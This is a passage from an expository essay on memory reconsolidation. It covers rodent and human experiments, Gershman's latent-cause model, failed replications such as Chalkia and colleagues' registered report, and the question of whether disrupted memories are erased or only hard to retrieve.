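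When they added a drug that inhibits HDAC2 to the procedure, extinction weakened even the month-old fear, and the effect lasted. Age had therefore made the memory harder to weaken without permanently fixing it. Because the treatment included both a drug and extensive extinction, the result is not evidence that recall alone can weaken an old memory.

Strongly trained memories also tend to resist destabilisation. Mice given extra training showed more fear after a reminder and a protein synthesis inhibitor. But laboratories don't agree on what counts as strong training. In one experiment, a 0.8-milliamp foot shock counted as strong and produced a memory that was hard to destabilise. In another, two 0.75-milliamp shocks counted as weak, and the memory was easy to destabilise.

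### Long reminders and surprising ones

The length of a reminder can determine which memory an amnesia-inducing treatment disrupts. Medaka fish that had a single reminder before the treatment lost their fear. Fish that had many reminders kept it, and seemed instead to lose their newer memory that the cue was safe, called the extinction memory. Experiments on mice, rats and crabs gave similar results. Researchers call this trace dominance, the idea that a treatment disrupts whichever memory controls the animal's behaviour at the time. The fear memory is in control after one reminder, and the extinction memory takes over after many.

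The trace dominance rule doesn't always hold. LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader (2003), in *Intra-amygdala anisomycin blocks the reconsolidation of briefly reactivated or extinguished auditory fear*, gave rats a brief reminder of one tone and an extinction session with another, then infused anisomycin or a drug-free solution. Under the rule, anisomycin should have preserved the rats' fear of the extinguished tone. Instead, it reduced their fear of both tones, and LeDoux and colleagues concluded that reconsolidation was the dominant process in the amygdala.

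Many researchers think surprise is the decisive condition. If everything happens as the animal expects, the memory needs no correction and may stay stable. *On the role of hippocampal protein synthesis in the consolidation and reconsolidation* reports a test of object recognition, the ability to remember which objects have been explored before. When the researchers reminded animals with familiar objects only and then infused anisomycin into the hippocampus, memory was unaffected. When they put a new object beside a familiar one and infused the drug straight afterwards, memory was impaired.

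A change in timing can also be the surprise. Tavares and colleagues taught rats when a reward would become available, then unexpectedly changed the delay. The next day, the rats expected the reward at a different time. They still knew how to get the reward, but one detail of what they knew had changed. This is closer to the everyday sense of updating a memory than the amnesia that anisomycin causes.

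But surprise isn't clearly necessary. Duvarci and Nader (2004) reminded rats with a tone-shock pairing identical to the training, and still reported an effect that they attributed to reconsolidation. It's plausible that a rat trained only once is still surprised by a second shock, but this explanation would be more convincing if someone had measured the surprise first.

### The same cause or a new one

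Samuel Gershman and colleagues tried to explain these conditions with a single idea in *The computational nature of memory modification*. In their model, an animal assumes that hidden, or "latent", causes produce the events it experiences. During training, it attributes the tones and shocks to one cause. When a tone comes alone the next day, the animal infers whether the same cause or a new one produced it. If the old cause seems more likely, the animal modifies the old memory; otherwise, it starts a new memory and leaves the old one almost unchanged.

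The model gives each cause its own strength, *w*, which is how much shock the animal expects when that cause produces a tone. It then scores the old cause by multiplying three numbers:

- how often and how recently the cause was active, found by adding up 1/(time since the event) over all the events it produced;
- how well it predicts the tone, compared with a new cause;
- how well it predicts the absence of a shock, compared with a new cause, which is *e* to the power −*w*²/0.8.

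A new cause always scores 0.1, to allow for the unexpected. The 0.8 is twice the variance that the animal assumes for the shock, and a day counts as 20 units of time.

Suppose a rat has had three pairings of tone and shock, and a day later it hears the tone alone. In the model, the rat can go over each pairing up to three times, correcting 30% of its error each time, so its expectation of a shock ends up close to 1. The first number is 3/20, or 0.15. The second is about 1.58, because the rat has heard this tone before and the tone is that many times as likely under the old cause. The third is only 0.29, because the rat expected a shock. Their product is about 0.07, against 0.1 for a new cause, so the probability that the old cause is at work is 0.07/0.17, or about 40%.

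In the model, a protein synthesis inhibitor removes that share of the old memory's strength. If the probability is 40%, the drug cuts the strength from 1 to 0.6. The table uses the same calculation for other reminders and ignores what the rat learns from the reminder itself.

| Reminder before the drug | Probability of the old cause | Strength before and after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| One tone, a day after training | 40% | 1 → 0.60 |
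| One tone, a month after training | 6% | 1 → 0.94 |
| One tone, a day after training with a shock 1.5 times as intense | 12% | 1.5 → 1.31 |
| A second tone, about 70 minutes after the first | 4% | 1 → 0.96 |

An old memory resists disruption because its distant cause has become an unlikely explanation for a tone played now. A memory of an intense shock resists because the missing shock is too surprising to fit the old cause. A second tone soon after the first does little because the rat has already attributed the first to a new cause, which is the obvious explanation for the second as well. Experimenters did find that an inhibitor given after two reminders spared the fear memory when the reminders were an hour apart, and did more damage when they were 6 hours, a day or a week apart.

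This simplified arithmetic gives the wrong prediction for longer training. If the rat has ten pairings instead of three, its expectation of shock hardly changes, since it was already close to 1, but the old cause now accounts for many more events. The old cause's probability rises to about 71%, so more training would make the memory easier to disrupt. The paper's full simulations show the opposite, matching the experiments, so the prediction depends on details missing from this sketch. The drug rule can explain why fear survives a long reminder, but not why a drug would undo extinction, because the extinction memory's expected shock is already zero and the inhibitor has nothing to remove.

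The model's most interesting success involves a drug-free procedure. In 2009 Monfils and colleagues reported that rats regained less fear after extinction if they had received a single reminder between ten minutes and an hour before extinction began. A six-hour gap removed the benefit. The result is puzzling because the reminder is a tone without a shock, like the first trial of ordinary extinction, and the only obvious difference is the pause after it.

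In the model, the rat uses the pause to go over the reminder again. On the first pass, it gives the old cause a probability of 40% and, because the shock didn't come, lowers the old strength from 1 to 0.88. This makes the missing shock less surprising, so on the second pass the probability rises to 48% and the strength falls to 0.75. On the third pass they reach 54% and 0.63. The old cause is now the more likely explanation, so the extinction trials that follow keep weakening the old memory. Without the pause, the rat has time for only one pass and attributes extinction to a new cause. If the pause is too long, the old cause becomes unlikely again because so much time has passed.

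Gershman's team used nearly the same settings for every simulation, so they didn't need a new assumption to explain each result. But they chose those settings to reproduce the known pattern of findings, and nobody has observed a rat mentally rehearsing a tone in its cage. That idea can be tested, because under the model, giving the rat another task during the pause should abolish the benefit.

### When the amnesia doesn't appear

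A good theory of when memories become vulnerable should also predict when they don't, and many rodent experiments have unexpectedly failed to disrupt a memory after a reminder. In 2021, Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten's laboratory in Leuven reported experiments on rats that had learned to fear a tone. In four of them, the researchers gave propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, after a reminder. In two they gave rapamycin, which inhibits mTORC1, and in another they gave anisomycin or cycloheximide, which both inhibit protein synthesis. They used standard procedures, and some experiments copied published ones exactly. No drug reduced the rats' later fear of the tone.

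The drugs did affect the rats. Propranolol reduced freezing while it was in the body, the others changed the rats' weight, and cycloheximide interfered with the consolidation of extinction. These results don't directly contradict the experiment by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, because the Leuven rats received injections that spread through the whole body instead of infusions into the amygdala. But many published claims of reconsolidation also rely on such injections, and any treatment for people would probably spread through the whole body too.

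Reminders before extinction have also had mixed results. Costanzi and colleagues found no benefit in mice, and Chan and colleagues found none when they tested whether fear returned in another place or after a fresh shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* suggests why. Costanzi's team gave the reminder 29 days after training, when the old cause would have become unlikely. Chan's team used different boxes in different rooms for training and extinction, whereas Monfils and colleagues changed the box but kept the same room. In the simulations, an unfamiliar setting led the rat to infer a new cause.

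Those explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results, and neither study varied the feature that supposedly made the difference. They also don't explain why Luyten and Beckers (2017), who preregistered their methods and copied the original rat procedure as closely as they could, found no benefit.

Schroyens and colleagues argue that researchers habitually fit their explanations to their results. When a reminder and a drug produce amnesia, researchers conclude that they have blocked reconsolidation. When they don't, researchers conclude that the memory was too old or too strong, or that the reminder was too long, too short or not surprising enough. Almost any result fits the theory, because no one has said in advance how old or strong a memory can be, or how surprising a reminder must be. Comparable studies of rats and mice that had learned to fear a place have reported success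 with very different lengths of reminder, and finding one that works is largely trial and error.

The procedure can be sensitive to small changes. In a recent experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained rats thoroughly to perform an action for a reward, then gave them MK-801, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, before a reminder. The drug impaired later performance if the reminder came 48 hours after training but not if it came after 24. The impairment also disappeared if the researchers handled the rats and injected them with salt water between training and the reminder. Such effects may be real, but if an extra injection of salt water is enough to prevent amnesia, a laboratory can easily miss the effect or explain away its absence.

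The failures are probably more common than the published record suggests. Schroyens and colleagues report signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour positive results. They accept that reminders combined with treatments can cause amnesia, but they object to calling every such case reconsolidation. They prefer the neutral phrase "reminder-dependent amnesia" for the observation itself.

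Lee and colleagues, who study reconsolidation, had already conceded in 2017 that a reminder doesn't always destabilise a memory, and wrote that the field needed direct markers of destabilisation instead of inferring it from behaviour. They also argued that the rival explanations are too narrow. For example, an unusual bodily state while a drug is acting might make a memory hard to retrieve later, but it is less clear how this would explain the effects of extinction or a competing task after a reminder, since neither involves a drug. Radiske and colleagues repeated the call for markers in 2024, and acknowledged that researchers don't fully understand the conditions that apply to real-life memories.

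Researchers could answer the objection if they had a reliable marker, a pattern of brain activity showing that a reminder had destabilised a memory. If a rat showed the pattern, received an effective dose of anisomycin and still remembered perfectly well a day later, nobody could claim that the memory had been too old to destabilise. Radiske and colleagues have a candidate from their own work, a coupling between slow and fast rhythms in the rat hippocampus during recall that seems to destabilise memory. Until researchers routinely check such a marker before they look at behaviour, a failure to find amnesia will count for less against the theory than it should.

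### Rats without the drug

The untreated rats have been debated much less than the treated ones, but they matter more to the question of whether recall wears memories down. In the experiment by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, rats given a drug-free solution also had the reminder. If it destabilised their memories too, they restored them well enough to go on fearing the tone. The treated rats developed amnesia because the drug stopped this restoration. Lee and colleagues note that an animal is unlikely to encounter one of these drugs outside a laboratory.

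These rats might have lost details that measuring freezing can't detect, but an animal can evidently be reminded of an association without losing it.

New experience after a reminder is a more natural way to change a memory than a drug. A rat can come to fear a place it remembers as harmless if it has a bad experience there soon after a reminder, and extinction soon after a reminder sometimes weakens fear. Such changes would lose information if they replaced the earlier content, but the updated memory may describe the present better than the original did. For example, an accurate memory of when food used to arrive is of little use to an animal once the feeding time has changed.

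Recall also doesn't always open a memory to change. Rats with blocked NMDA receptors still froze at the tone, but their memories were protected from anisomycin, and animals that met only familiar objects kept their object memories despite the drug. In the latent-cause model, if a tone brings exactly the shock that the rat expects, the error is zero and the memory's strength doesn't change, however many times the rat has heard the tone. The 2014 claim that a lossy memory must decay under repeated retrieval doesn't account for this possibility. Nobody knows how often ordinary recall meets the conditions for change, because experimenters deliberately use young memories and carefully timed reminders to meet them.

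## Whether reconsolidation can be shown in people

Researchers cannot infuse anisomycin into a volunteer's amygdala, so they look for reconsolidation in people using milder treatments. After reminding people of a memory, they usually teach them something new, put them through extinction or give them propranolol, a common heart drug.

*Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) describes an early attempt, reported by Rubin in 1976, with 28 patients whose delusions, obsessions, compulsions or hallucinations had resisted treatment. The patients brought on their symptoms and then received electroconvulsive shock while awake. Rubin reported relief that lasted up to ten years in some of them. Better-controlled work by Squire, Slater and Chace, published the same year, cast doubt on the idea that a reminder makes human memories vulnerable to such shocks. Interest then faded until Nader, Schafe and LeDoux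 published their rat experiment in 2000.

### Seven requirements

Most human experiments measure only behaviour, and many things besides reconsolidation can change how people behave after a reminder. Schroyens and colleagues list seven requirements that researchers have proposed for ruling out these other causes.

| What the researchers do | What should happen if they have disrupted reconsolidation |
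|---|---|
| Wait at least a day after the learning | No prediction, but the wait avoids disrupting ordinary consolidation |
| Give some people a reminder, some the treatment, some both and some neither | Only the combination changes the memory |
| Give the treatment after the reminder, not before | No prediction, but the order keeps the treatment from affecting the reminder |
| Delay the treatment for some people | It stops working after one to six hours |
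| Test people soon after the treatment and again later | The memory changes only at the later test |
| Remind people of one memory and not another | Only the reminded memory changes |
| Test again after a long time, in a new place or after a fresh shock | The old memory does not recover |

The second requirement is hard to meet. Suppose untreated people score 80 on a memory test, those who get only a reminder score 75, and those who only learn something new score 70. If people who get both score 65, the two losses have simply added up. Only a clearly lower score, such as 40, would suggest that the reminder had made the memory vulnerable. Elsey warns that testing for such an interaction usually takes a large sample. Detecting an interaction as reliably as a difference of the same size between two groups takes four times as many people, because there are twice as many groups and each must be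 twice as big.

Few studies test all the proposed requirements for showing reconsolidation. According to Schroyens and colleagues, a 2016 review by Tom Hardwicke found that none of 168 human studies met them all. A 2018 review by Elsey, Van Ast and Kindt found that only 2 of 91 had tested them all. The reviews used slightly different lists: Hardwicke's left out the check that only the reminded memory changes, and the 2018 review left out the order of reminder and treatment and the test for recovery. Both reviews also found studies that had tested a requirement and failed to meet it.

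These counts are a little harsh on individual studies. Elsey points out that a researcher may reasonably skip a control group if earlier work has already shown what it would do, and that some studies address other questions, such as which reminders work. But even a study that met every requirement would show only that its results were consistent with reconsolidation. To conclude that reconsolidation caused them, researchers would also have to rule out every other cause.

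### Tapping 4-1-3-4-2

The first modern human study looked strong by these standards. In 2003 Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a short sequence of digits, such as 4-1-3-4-2, on a keyboard. The next day, a group of 16 tapped the old sequence a few times and then learned a new one. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence was about 57% lower than the day before, although their speed had fallen by only about 2%. People who did only one of these tasks on the second day, either tapping the old sequence or learning the new one, got better at the old sequence.

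Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, wanted to test whether the lost accuracy would come back, but they couldn't produce the loss. In four experiments with 64 people, they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, first with their own software and then with the original team's, and made the task harder in the last two experiments. On average, accuracy fell by less than 1% and speed rose by about 4%.

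A result can fail to reach statistical significance because the sample was too small, so they also calculated how strongly the results favoured "no loss". The combined accuracy results were 5.7 times as likely if the procedure caused no loss as if it caused one. Adding the original experiment reduced the figure to 2.1, which favours no loss only weakly. For speed, the figure was above 30 with or without that experiment.

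They then ran three more experiments with material more like everyday memories, in which 48 people learned a string of digits like a phone number or a string of letters like a password. The next day, 32 of them recalled it and then learned a second string, while the other 16 learned the second string without recalling the first. On the third day, the people who had recalled the first string scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the others scored 0.49. The difference wasn't reliable, but it was in the same direction as the findings on retrieval practice and the opposite of what reconsolidation theory predicts.

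Three other studies used versions of the tapping task, two of them with magnetic stimulation of the brain in place of new learning, and interpreted their results as support for reconsolidation. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that the expected drop in performance was missing from most conditions in these studies. Where it appeared, it was modest and disappeared during the test session. In later work on motor skills, *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* reports that a well-established skill is open to interference whether or not people retrieve it first, and *Re-stepping into the same river* attributes interference to competition between skills. The evidence that a reminder makes a motor skill fragile is now very weak.

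### A yellow square and a blue one

Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that a single reminder shortly before extinction kept rats' fear from returning. Schiller and colleagues tested the procedure in people the following year. They showed volunteers a yellow square and a blue square, and paired one of them with a mild shock to the wrist 37.5% of the times it appeared. They measured fear by the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat, and subtracted the response to the safe square from the response to the other.

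The next day, everyone saw both squares repeatedly without shocks. One group had seen the feared square once, ten minutes before this session. A second group had seen it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. On the third day, fear had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. A year later, some of the volunteers came back and received fresh shocks, and fear again returned only in the second and third groups.

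Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020) set out to repeat a treatment for fear that needed no drug and took ten minutes longer than the usual one. Their paper, *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, is a registered report, which means that before the researchers collected any data, a journal reviewed their plan and agreed to publish the results.

Under the exclusion rules in the original paper, Chalkia and colleagues would have had to drop about three-quarters of their first 35 participants, while Schiller's team had reported dropping only 8%. McIntosh and Chambers (2020) explain in *The three R's of scientific integrity* that the 8% covered only people who had completed all three days. Schiller's team had also dropped around half of everyone enrolled, by "a judgment call" after seeing participants' results from the first or second day. The team could not state a rule that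 reproduced all these decisions. Their closest attempt, a list of 11 conditions, matched 93% of the cases, and Chalkia and colleagues adopted it.

They tested 246 people and kept 124, nearly three times as many as in the corresponding two groups of the original study. A sample of this size had a 90% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in earlier studies. Fear returned in both groups. From the end of extinction to the start of the next day's test, the response to the feared square grew by 0.21 in people who'd had the reminder and by 0.16 in people who hadn't, on a scale set by each person's reaction to the shock. That difference was well within chance. Fresh shocks also brought fear back equally in both groups.

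In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2020), Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers also reanalysed the original data. The benefit appeared only when they excluded the same people as Schiller's team had. When they applied any exclusion rule consistently, fear returned to a similar degree with and without a reminder. They couldn't check the exclusions in the original second experiment because data on some of the excluded people were missing. Even with the original sample, they couldn't confirm that experiment's reported result.

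Deciding which participants to keep after seeing part of their data can unintentionally create a difference between groups. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 experiment should no longer count as evidence for the effect. They add that its problems are not evidence about the quality of other studies, whose results are mixed. Chalkia and colleagues cite twelve human studies that found a benefit from the reminder and ten that didn't.

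A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto found that extinction training given soon after a memory is recalled had a small-to-moderate benefit for fear in people but no significant benefit in animals. This is surprising because the treatment was developed from research on rats. Studies with smaller samples also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 242 articles that tested, as Schiller's team did, whether people's fear returns with time after extinction. They write that researchers have no common framework for running such tests. They also note that researchers calculate how well extinction has lasted in several ways, and that this flexibility may make results harder to replicate. Their review was not preregistered, and they did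 not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies were too different.

### Half an hour, six hours, a day

The procedure still has supporters. In *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025), Ni, Wang and colleagues, including Schiller, tested when the benefit appears. In their first experiment, with 57 adults, a reminder before extinction reduced the return of fear just 30 minutes after extinction ended.

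In their second experiment, 79 adults learned to fear two cues, then were reminded of only one before going through extinction for both. Different groups took the test 30 minutes, 6 hours or 24 hours later.

| Time of test after extinction | Fear of the reminded cue | Fear of the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Did not return | Did not return |
| 6 hours | Returned | Returned |
| 24 hours | Did not return | Returned |

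The result after 24 hours is what reconsolidation theory predicts, because the treatment weakened only the reminded memory. The result after 30 minutes does not fit the theory, because half an hour is too short for a process that is supposed to take hours, and because the benefit spread to a cue that participants had not been reminded of. Ni and colleagues propose that a second, faster process, similar to the deliberate suppression of unwanted thoughts, caused the early benefit. In a third experiment, with 75 adults, they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling thoughts, and the early benefit disappeared.

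In the reviews published with *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, reviewers raise several doubts, including about how unevenly people were excluded across groups. All eight people dropped after the first day of the first experiment came from the group without a reminder. In the second experiment, 19 of the 37 people dropped after the second day came from the 30-minute group and only 5 from the 6-hour group. Ni and colleagues answer that their results hold when they include the people dropped for failing to learn.

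A more serious doubt concerns how they measured the return of fear. Like Schiller's team, they subtracted the response to a safe cue from the response to the feared cue. If both responses rise by 0.3 between extinction and the test, the measure is zero, which looks like no return of fear even though people are reacting more strongly to the feared cue. One reviewer noticed that the 30-minute group's response to the safe cue was unusually high at the start of the test, and suggested that this alone might explain why the group seemed to differ from the 6-hour group. Another pointed out that the equal results for the two cues after 30 minutes could mean that the first experiment's effect had failed to replicate, rather than spread to both cues.

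Researchers have also tried the procedure on problems other than fear. *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* describes an experiment in which a reminder followed by extinction reduced the craving that drug cues caused in abstinent heroin users. The researchers measured craving in the laboratory, so the result doesn't show that the procedure prevents relapse.

Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on helplessness in another registered report, *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*. On the first day, 60 people tried to solve anagrams, most of which had time limits too short to allow a solution. On the second day, they did arithmetic. One group succeeded from the start, another failed briefly and then succeeded, and the third kept failing. The brief failure was meant to bring back the helplessness so that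 success could change it.

On the third day, everyone returned to the anagrams. Motivation and performance had fallen during the study, but the groups did not differ reliably in behaviour, self-reports or brain activity. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The reminder was also indirect, and failing at sums might not remind someone of failing at anagrams.

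### Propranolol

Giving people propranolol comes closest to what researchers did with rats, because the drug acts directly on the brain. In 2009 Kindt and colleagues gave it to healthy volunteers before reminding them of a picture that had come with a shock. A day later, the picture no longer increased their startle reflex, the blink at a sudden loud noise, which is stronger when people are afraid. But they still knew that the picture had predicted a shock.

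So the treatment had weakened an emotional reaction but left memory of the facts intact. Forster and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of people with a phobia of spiders. After treatment, the participants no longer showed the physical response but said they were still afraid. If this is reconsolidation, it changes only part of what people learned.

The timing of the pill is a weakness in such studies. Propranolol takes time to reach its peak in the blood, so researchers often give it before the reminder. Elsey accepts that the drug can still act at the right moment, but prefers giving it afterwards. A drug already present during the reminder might work in other ways, such as through a lasting effect on retrieval.

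Giving propranolol after the reminder hasn't always worked either. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, a laboratory tried to repeat its own earlier finding that a reminder has to contain a surprise, but not too many. Three groups each had a different reminder, with no surprise, one surprise or several, and all took propranolol straight afterwards. The drug should have reduced fear in the group with one surprise, but it didn't. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the two comparison groups didn't show clear fear the next day.

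The real test is in patients, where the results are poor. Schroyens and colleagues cite two trials in which a reminder combined with propranolol or a similar treatment clearly helped people with phobias or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), four with mixed results and six with no effect. In one of the mixed trials, the treatment reduced patients' heart rate and sweating while they imagined the traumatic event, but not their symptoms. Five other studies are weak evidence because they had no placebo group, and one of these compared patients only with people who had refused the treatment.

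Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping memory at scale*, also contrast encouraging results in healthy volunteers with mixed results in PTSD trials. They suggest that a fear memory depends on a network of brain regions, so that when a drug disrupts one region, the others compensate. That could be right, but their evidence comes mainly from rodents, and the drug treatments also first seemed to work in rodents.

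Some of the successes may not involve reconsolidation. A reminder usually presents a cue without its former outcome, so it also causes some extinction, and propranolol might strengthen that learning. People might also find a memory harder to retrieve in their normal state if they last recalled it under the drug, an explanation known as state dependence.

### The blue basket

The best-supported human effect comes from a memory task in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues, 2007). People memorised a set of everyday objects, such as a balloon and a sock, and learned a second set two days later. Just before learning the second set, one group went back to the same room and described the general procedure of the first session. The other group learned the second set somewhere else, with no reminder. After another two days, the researchers asked everyone to recall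 the first set. People who'd had the reminder mixed in more objects from the second set than the others did.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the final test straight after the second set. This time the reminder made no difference. Reconsolidation theory predicts this, since the reactivated memory would not yet have had time to settle again with the new objects in it.

The effect seems large. A 2017 meta-analysis by Scully and colleagues combined eight measurements of these intrusions and found that people who'd had a reminder made more of them than the others, by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. In *The time window of reconsolidation* (2022), Parks, Mohawk and colleagues used that figure to plan a direct replication of both experiments, with 132 people in six groups of 22. The experimenter showed the reminder groups the blue basket from the first session, asked "Do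 you remember this blue basket and what we did with it?" and stopped them if they started to name the objects.

With a two-day wait before the test, the reminder increased intrusions by 1.01 standard deviations. With an immediate test, the increase was only 0.26, which could easily be chance. Because each group had only 22 people, the estimates are imprecise, and the true size of the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6. Still, an independent laboratory clearly found the effect, which has not happened in a comparable direct test of the tapping experiment or Schiller's.

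The effect may not extend to other material. Wichert and colleagues reported that learning new pictures after a reminder changed people's memory of pictures from a week before, while a reminder or new learning alone did not. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues tried to replicate this with 96 people in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* (2017) and failed. *Controlling unwanted memories* adds that the new learning in Wichert's work had to be strong, because memories changed more in people who studied the new pictures three times than in people who studied them once.

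Even where the effect is solid, it consists mostly of added objects. In the replication with a two-day wait, people who'd had the reminder also recalled somewhat fewer of the original objects than people who hadn't. But the statistical evidence for that loss was very weak, and Hupbach and colleagues had found no such difference. Someone who recalls "sock, balloon, spoon" when the spoon came from the second set still remembers the sock and the balloon. As with the museum photographs, the error may be in their memory of where each item came from.

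The additions also have a simpler explanation. People who learn the second set in the original room, while thinking about the first session, may associate both sets with that room. When they try to recall the first set there, the room reminds them of both, so intrusions can occur without any change to the first memory.

This account seems to predict intrusions on an immediate test as well. Sederberg and colleagues replied in 2011 that people tested immediately can tell which objects they saw that day and leave them out, which is harder after two days. One result from the replication supports their explanation. The two-day wait raised intrusions by 1.20 standard deviations in people who'd had the reminder, but also by 0.89 in people who hadn't. If the delay mattered only because a reactivated memory needed time to settle, it should have made little difference to people who hadn't had the reminder.

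Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, tested state dependence by manipulating people's moods. In two experiments, they found intrusions of this kind only when people were in the same mood in every session. They concluded that people can combine new information with an old memory without reconsolidation, and that the result appears when they are in the matching state. The finding counts against reconsolidation theory but doesn't refute it, because the wrong mood on the second day might have weakened the reminder, and the wrong mood at the test might have hidden a change that had already happened.

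Parks and colleagues, whose replication supports the theory, propose a way to test Sederberg's explanation. Researchers could make the two sets equally well learned, or keep people's minds busy during the immediate test so that they can't check which objects they saw that day. If the reminder then caused intrusions within minutes, reconsolidation would not be needed to explain why they appear two days later.

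## Whether a lost memory is erased or cannot be reached

The blue-basket result does not show what happened to the memory of the first set of objects. Similarly, the rats that stopped freezing after a reminder and anisomycin may have lost the memory of the shock, or they may still have had it and failed to retrieve it.

Only erasure would make storage lossy, because after a retrieval failure a better cue could still work.

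As with relapse after extinction, recovering a lost memory shows that it was still stored, but failing to recover it doesn't show that it was erased, because it may only need a cue that nobody has tried. Recovery is evidence of storage only if the cue didn't supply the answer. Someone who has forgotten a neighbour's name hasn't recovered it if a friend tells them. Likewise, a fresh shock might teach a rat a new fear instead of reviving the old one.

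### Back to the original state

In *Forgetting* (Davis, Loftus and colleagues, 2007), Davis argues that the total erasure of a memory "probably can never be proven". Researchers would have to find every cellular and molecular change that the learning caused and show that all of them had reversed, because any that remained might let a clever experimenter recover part of the memory. Nobody can make such measurements in any animal.

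If forgetting fully returned the brain to its original state, it would be a many-to-one step, like extinction in the Rescorla-Wagner model, because different histories would end in the same state. But information can be lost even if the brain stays changed. Suppose one mouse receives a shock in a striped chamber and another in a plain one, and a month later both are slightly nervous in any chamber. The change in their brains is evidence that something happened, but there may be nothing in either brain that identifies the chamber.

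Davis also points out that some forgotten information never entered long-term memory. People can't recall the number of a hotel room from 30 years ago, probably because they kept it only for the length of the stay. If so, this is neither erasure nor retrieval failure, since both require that the number was once in long-term memory.

### Three weeks later

In 2004, Duvarci and Nader tested whether fear memories survived in rats given anisomycin. If the drug had only suppressed the fear, the fear might have returned, as it does after extinction. They found neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement.

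*A Naturally-Occurring Histone Acetyltransferase Inhibitor Derived from Garcinia indica* describes a longer search for a lost memory, using a different drug, garcinol, which interferes with the control of genes. Researchers reminded rats of a tone they feared and infused garcinol into their amygdalas an hour later. They tested the rats the next day, a week later, and again after giving them three shocks in an unfamiliar chamber. Finally, they played the tone in yet another chamber. The loss of fear persisted in every test.

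Each failed test makes erasure more likely, though it's hard to say by how much. If erasure and retrieval failure seem equally likely at first, and each test would reveal a surviving memory 60% of the time, then three tests would all miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three failed tests would therefore raise the probability of erasure to about 94%. But the 60% is a guess, and a memory that one test misses is probably harder for the others to find too, so the true probability could be much lower.

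Other laboratories did see the fear return. Lattal and Abel (2004), in *Behavioral impairments caused by injections of the protein synthesis inhibitor anisomycin*, trained mice to fear a chamber and injected them with the drug either after training or after a later return to the chamber. Both groups froze less the next day. Three weeks later, the mice injected after training still froze less than normal, but those injected after the return visit froze as much as untreated mice. Lattal and Abel concluded that the drug had not disrupted reconsolidation.

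A shock can also bring the fear back. In *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, researchers infused anisomycin into the hippocampus after a brief reminder of a chamber, and the drug reduced freezing as expected. A later reminder shock restored the fear, even when the researchers gave anisomycin again after that shock, which should have stopped the animals from forming a lasting new fear. The researchers suggest that the brief reminder, combined with the drug, had produced something like extinction.

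Another explanation is state dependence, which can be checked by giving the drug again before the memory test. Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues reported in 2015 that doing so restored memory in rats made amnesic with cycloheximide. The hippocampus experiment counts against a strict version of this idea, because a shock doesn't recreate the drugged state. But a shock may be a strong enough reminder to work in any state.

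The experiments used different species, tasks and ways of giving the drug, so the drug may have erased the memory in Duvarci and Nader's experiment but only suppressed it in Lattal and Abel's.

### Blue light

In 2015 the neuroscientist Tomás Ryan and colleagues at MIT tried using blue light to switch on neurons directly, a cue that animals never meet in nature. They used mice in which active neurons in the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus, can be tagged with a light-sensitive protein. The antibiotic doxycycline blocks this tagging, so the researchers withdrew it about a day before training to tag the neurons that were active during training.

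The mice then received shocks in a chamber, followed immediately by an injection of anisomycin or salt water.

| Day after training | Where the mice were | Salt water | Anisomycin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training chamber | Froze strongly | Froze much less |
| 2 | Different chamber, light off | Did not freeze | Did not freeze |
| 2 | Different chamber, light on | Froze | Froze just as much |
| 3 | Training chamber | Froze | Froze much less |

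The light brought back a memory that the training chamber could not. A day later, the chamber still had little effect on the treated mice, so the light had not cured the amnesia.

This kind of amnesia had still not lifted after three weeks in Lattal and Abel's mice. Without the light, it would have looked like erasure, but Ryan's team found that the light still brought the memory back eight days after training.

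They also tested amnesia after a reminder. Mice returned to the training chamber two days after the shocks and then received anisomycin. The next day they froze less in the chamber, and the day after that, shining light on the tagged cells made the mice freeze again. At least in this experiment, blocking reconsolidation had not erased the memory.

However, the experimenters' tag was itself a stored record of which cells were active during learning. It survived because this dose of anisomycin didn't stop the cells from making the light-sensitive protein. The treated brain may have lost its own means of finding those cells.

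Mice in one control group explored the chamber without a shock and also had tagged cells, but light on those cells didn't make them freeze. In another control group, the researchers used a drug-controlled switch to disrupt activity in CA1, a later stage of the hippocampus, while the mice received the shocks. Light on their tagged cells didn't bring back a memory either. So the amnesic mice must have kept something in their brains, besides the tag, that linked the tagged cells to fear.

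### A shock that never happened there

They may also have kept something about the place. The evidence comes from a method that Ramirez and colleagues used in 2013 to create a false memory. They tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, then shocked the mice in a second chamber while reactivating those cells with light. Back in the first chamber, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes the general idea as presenting a new stimulus while artificially activating an old memory, so that the animal associates the two.

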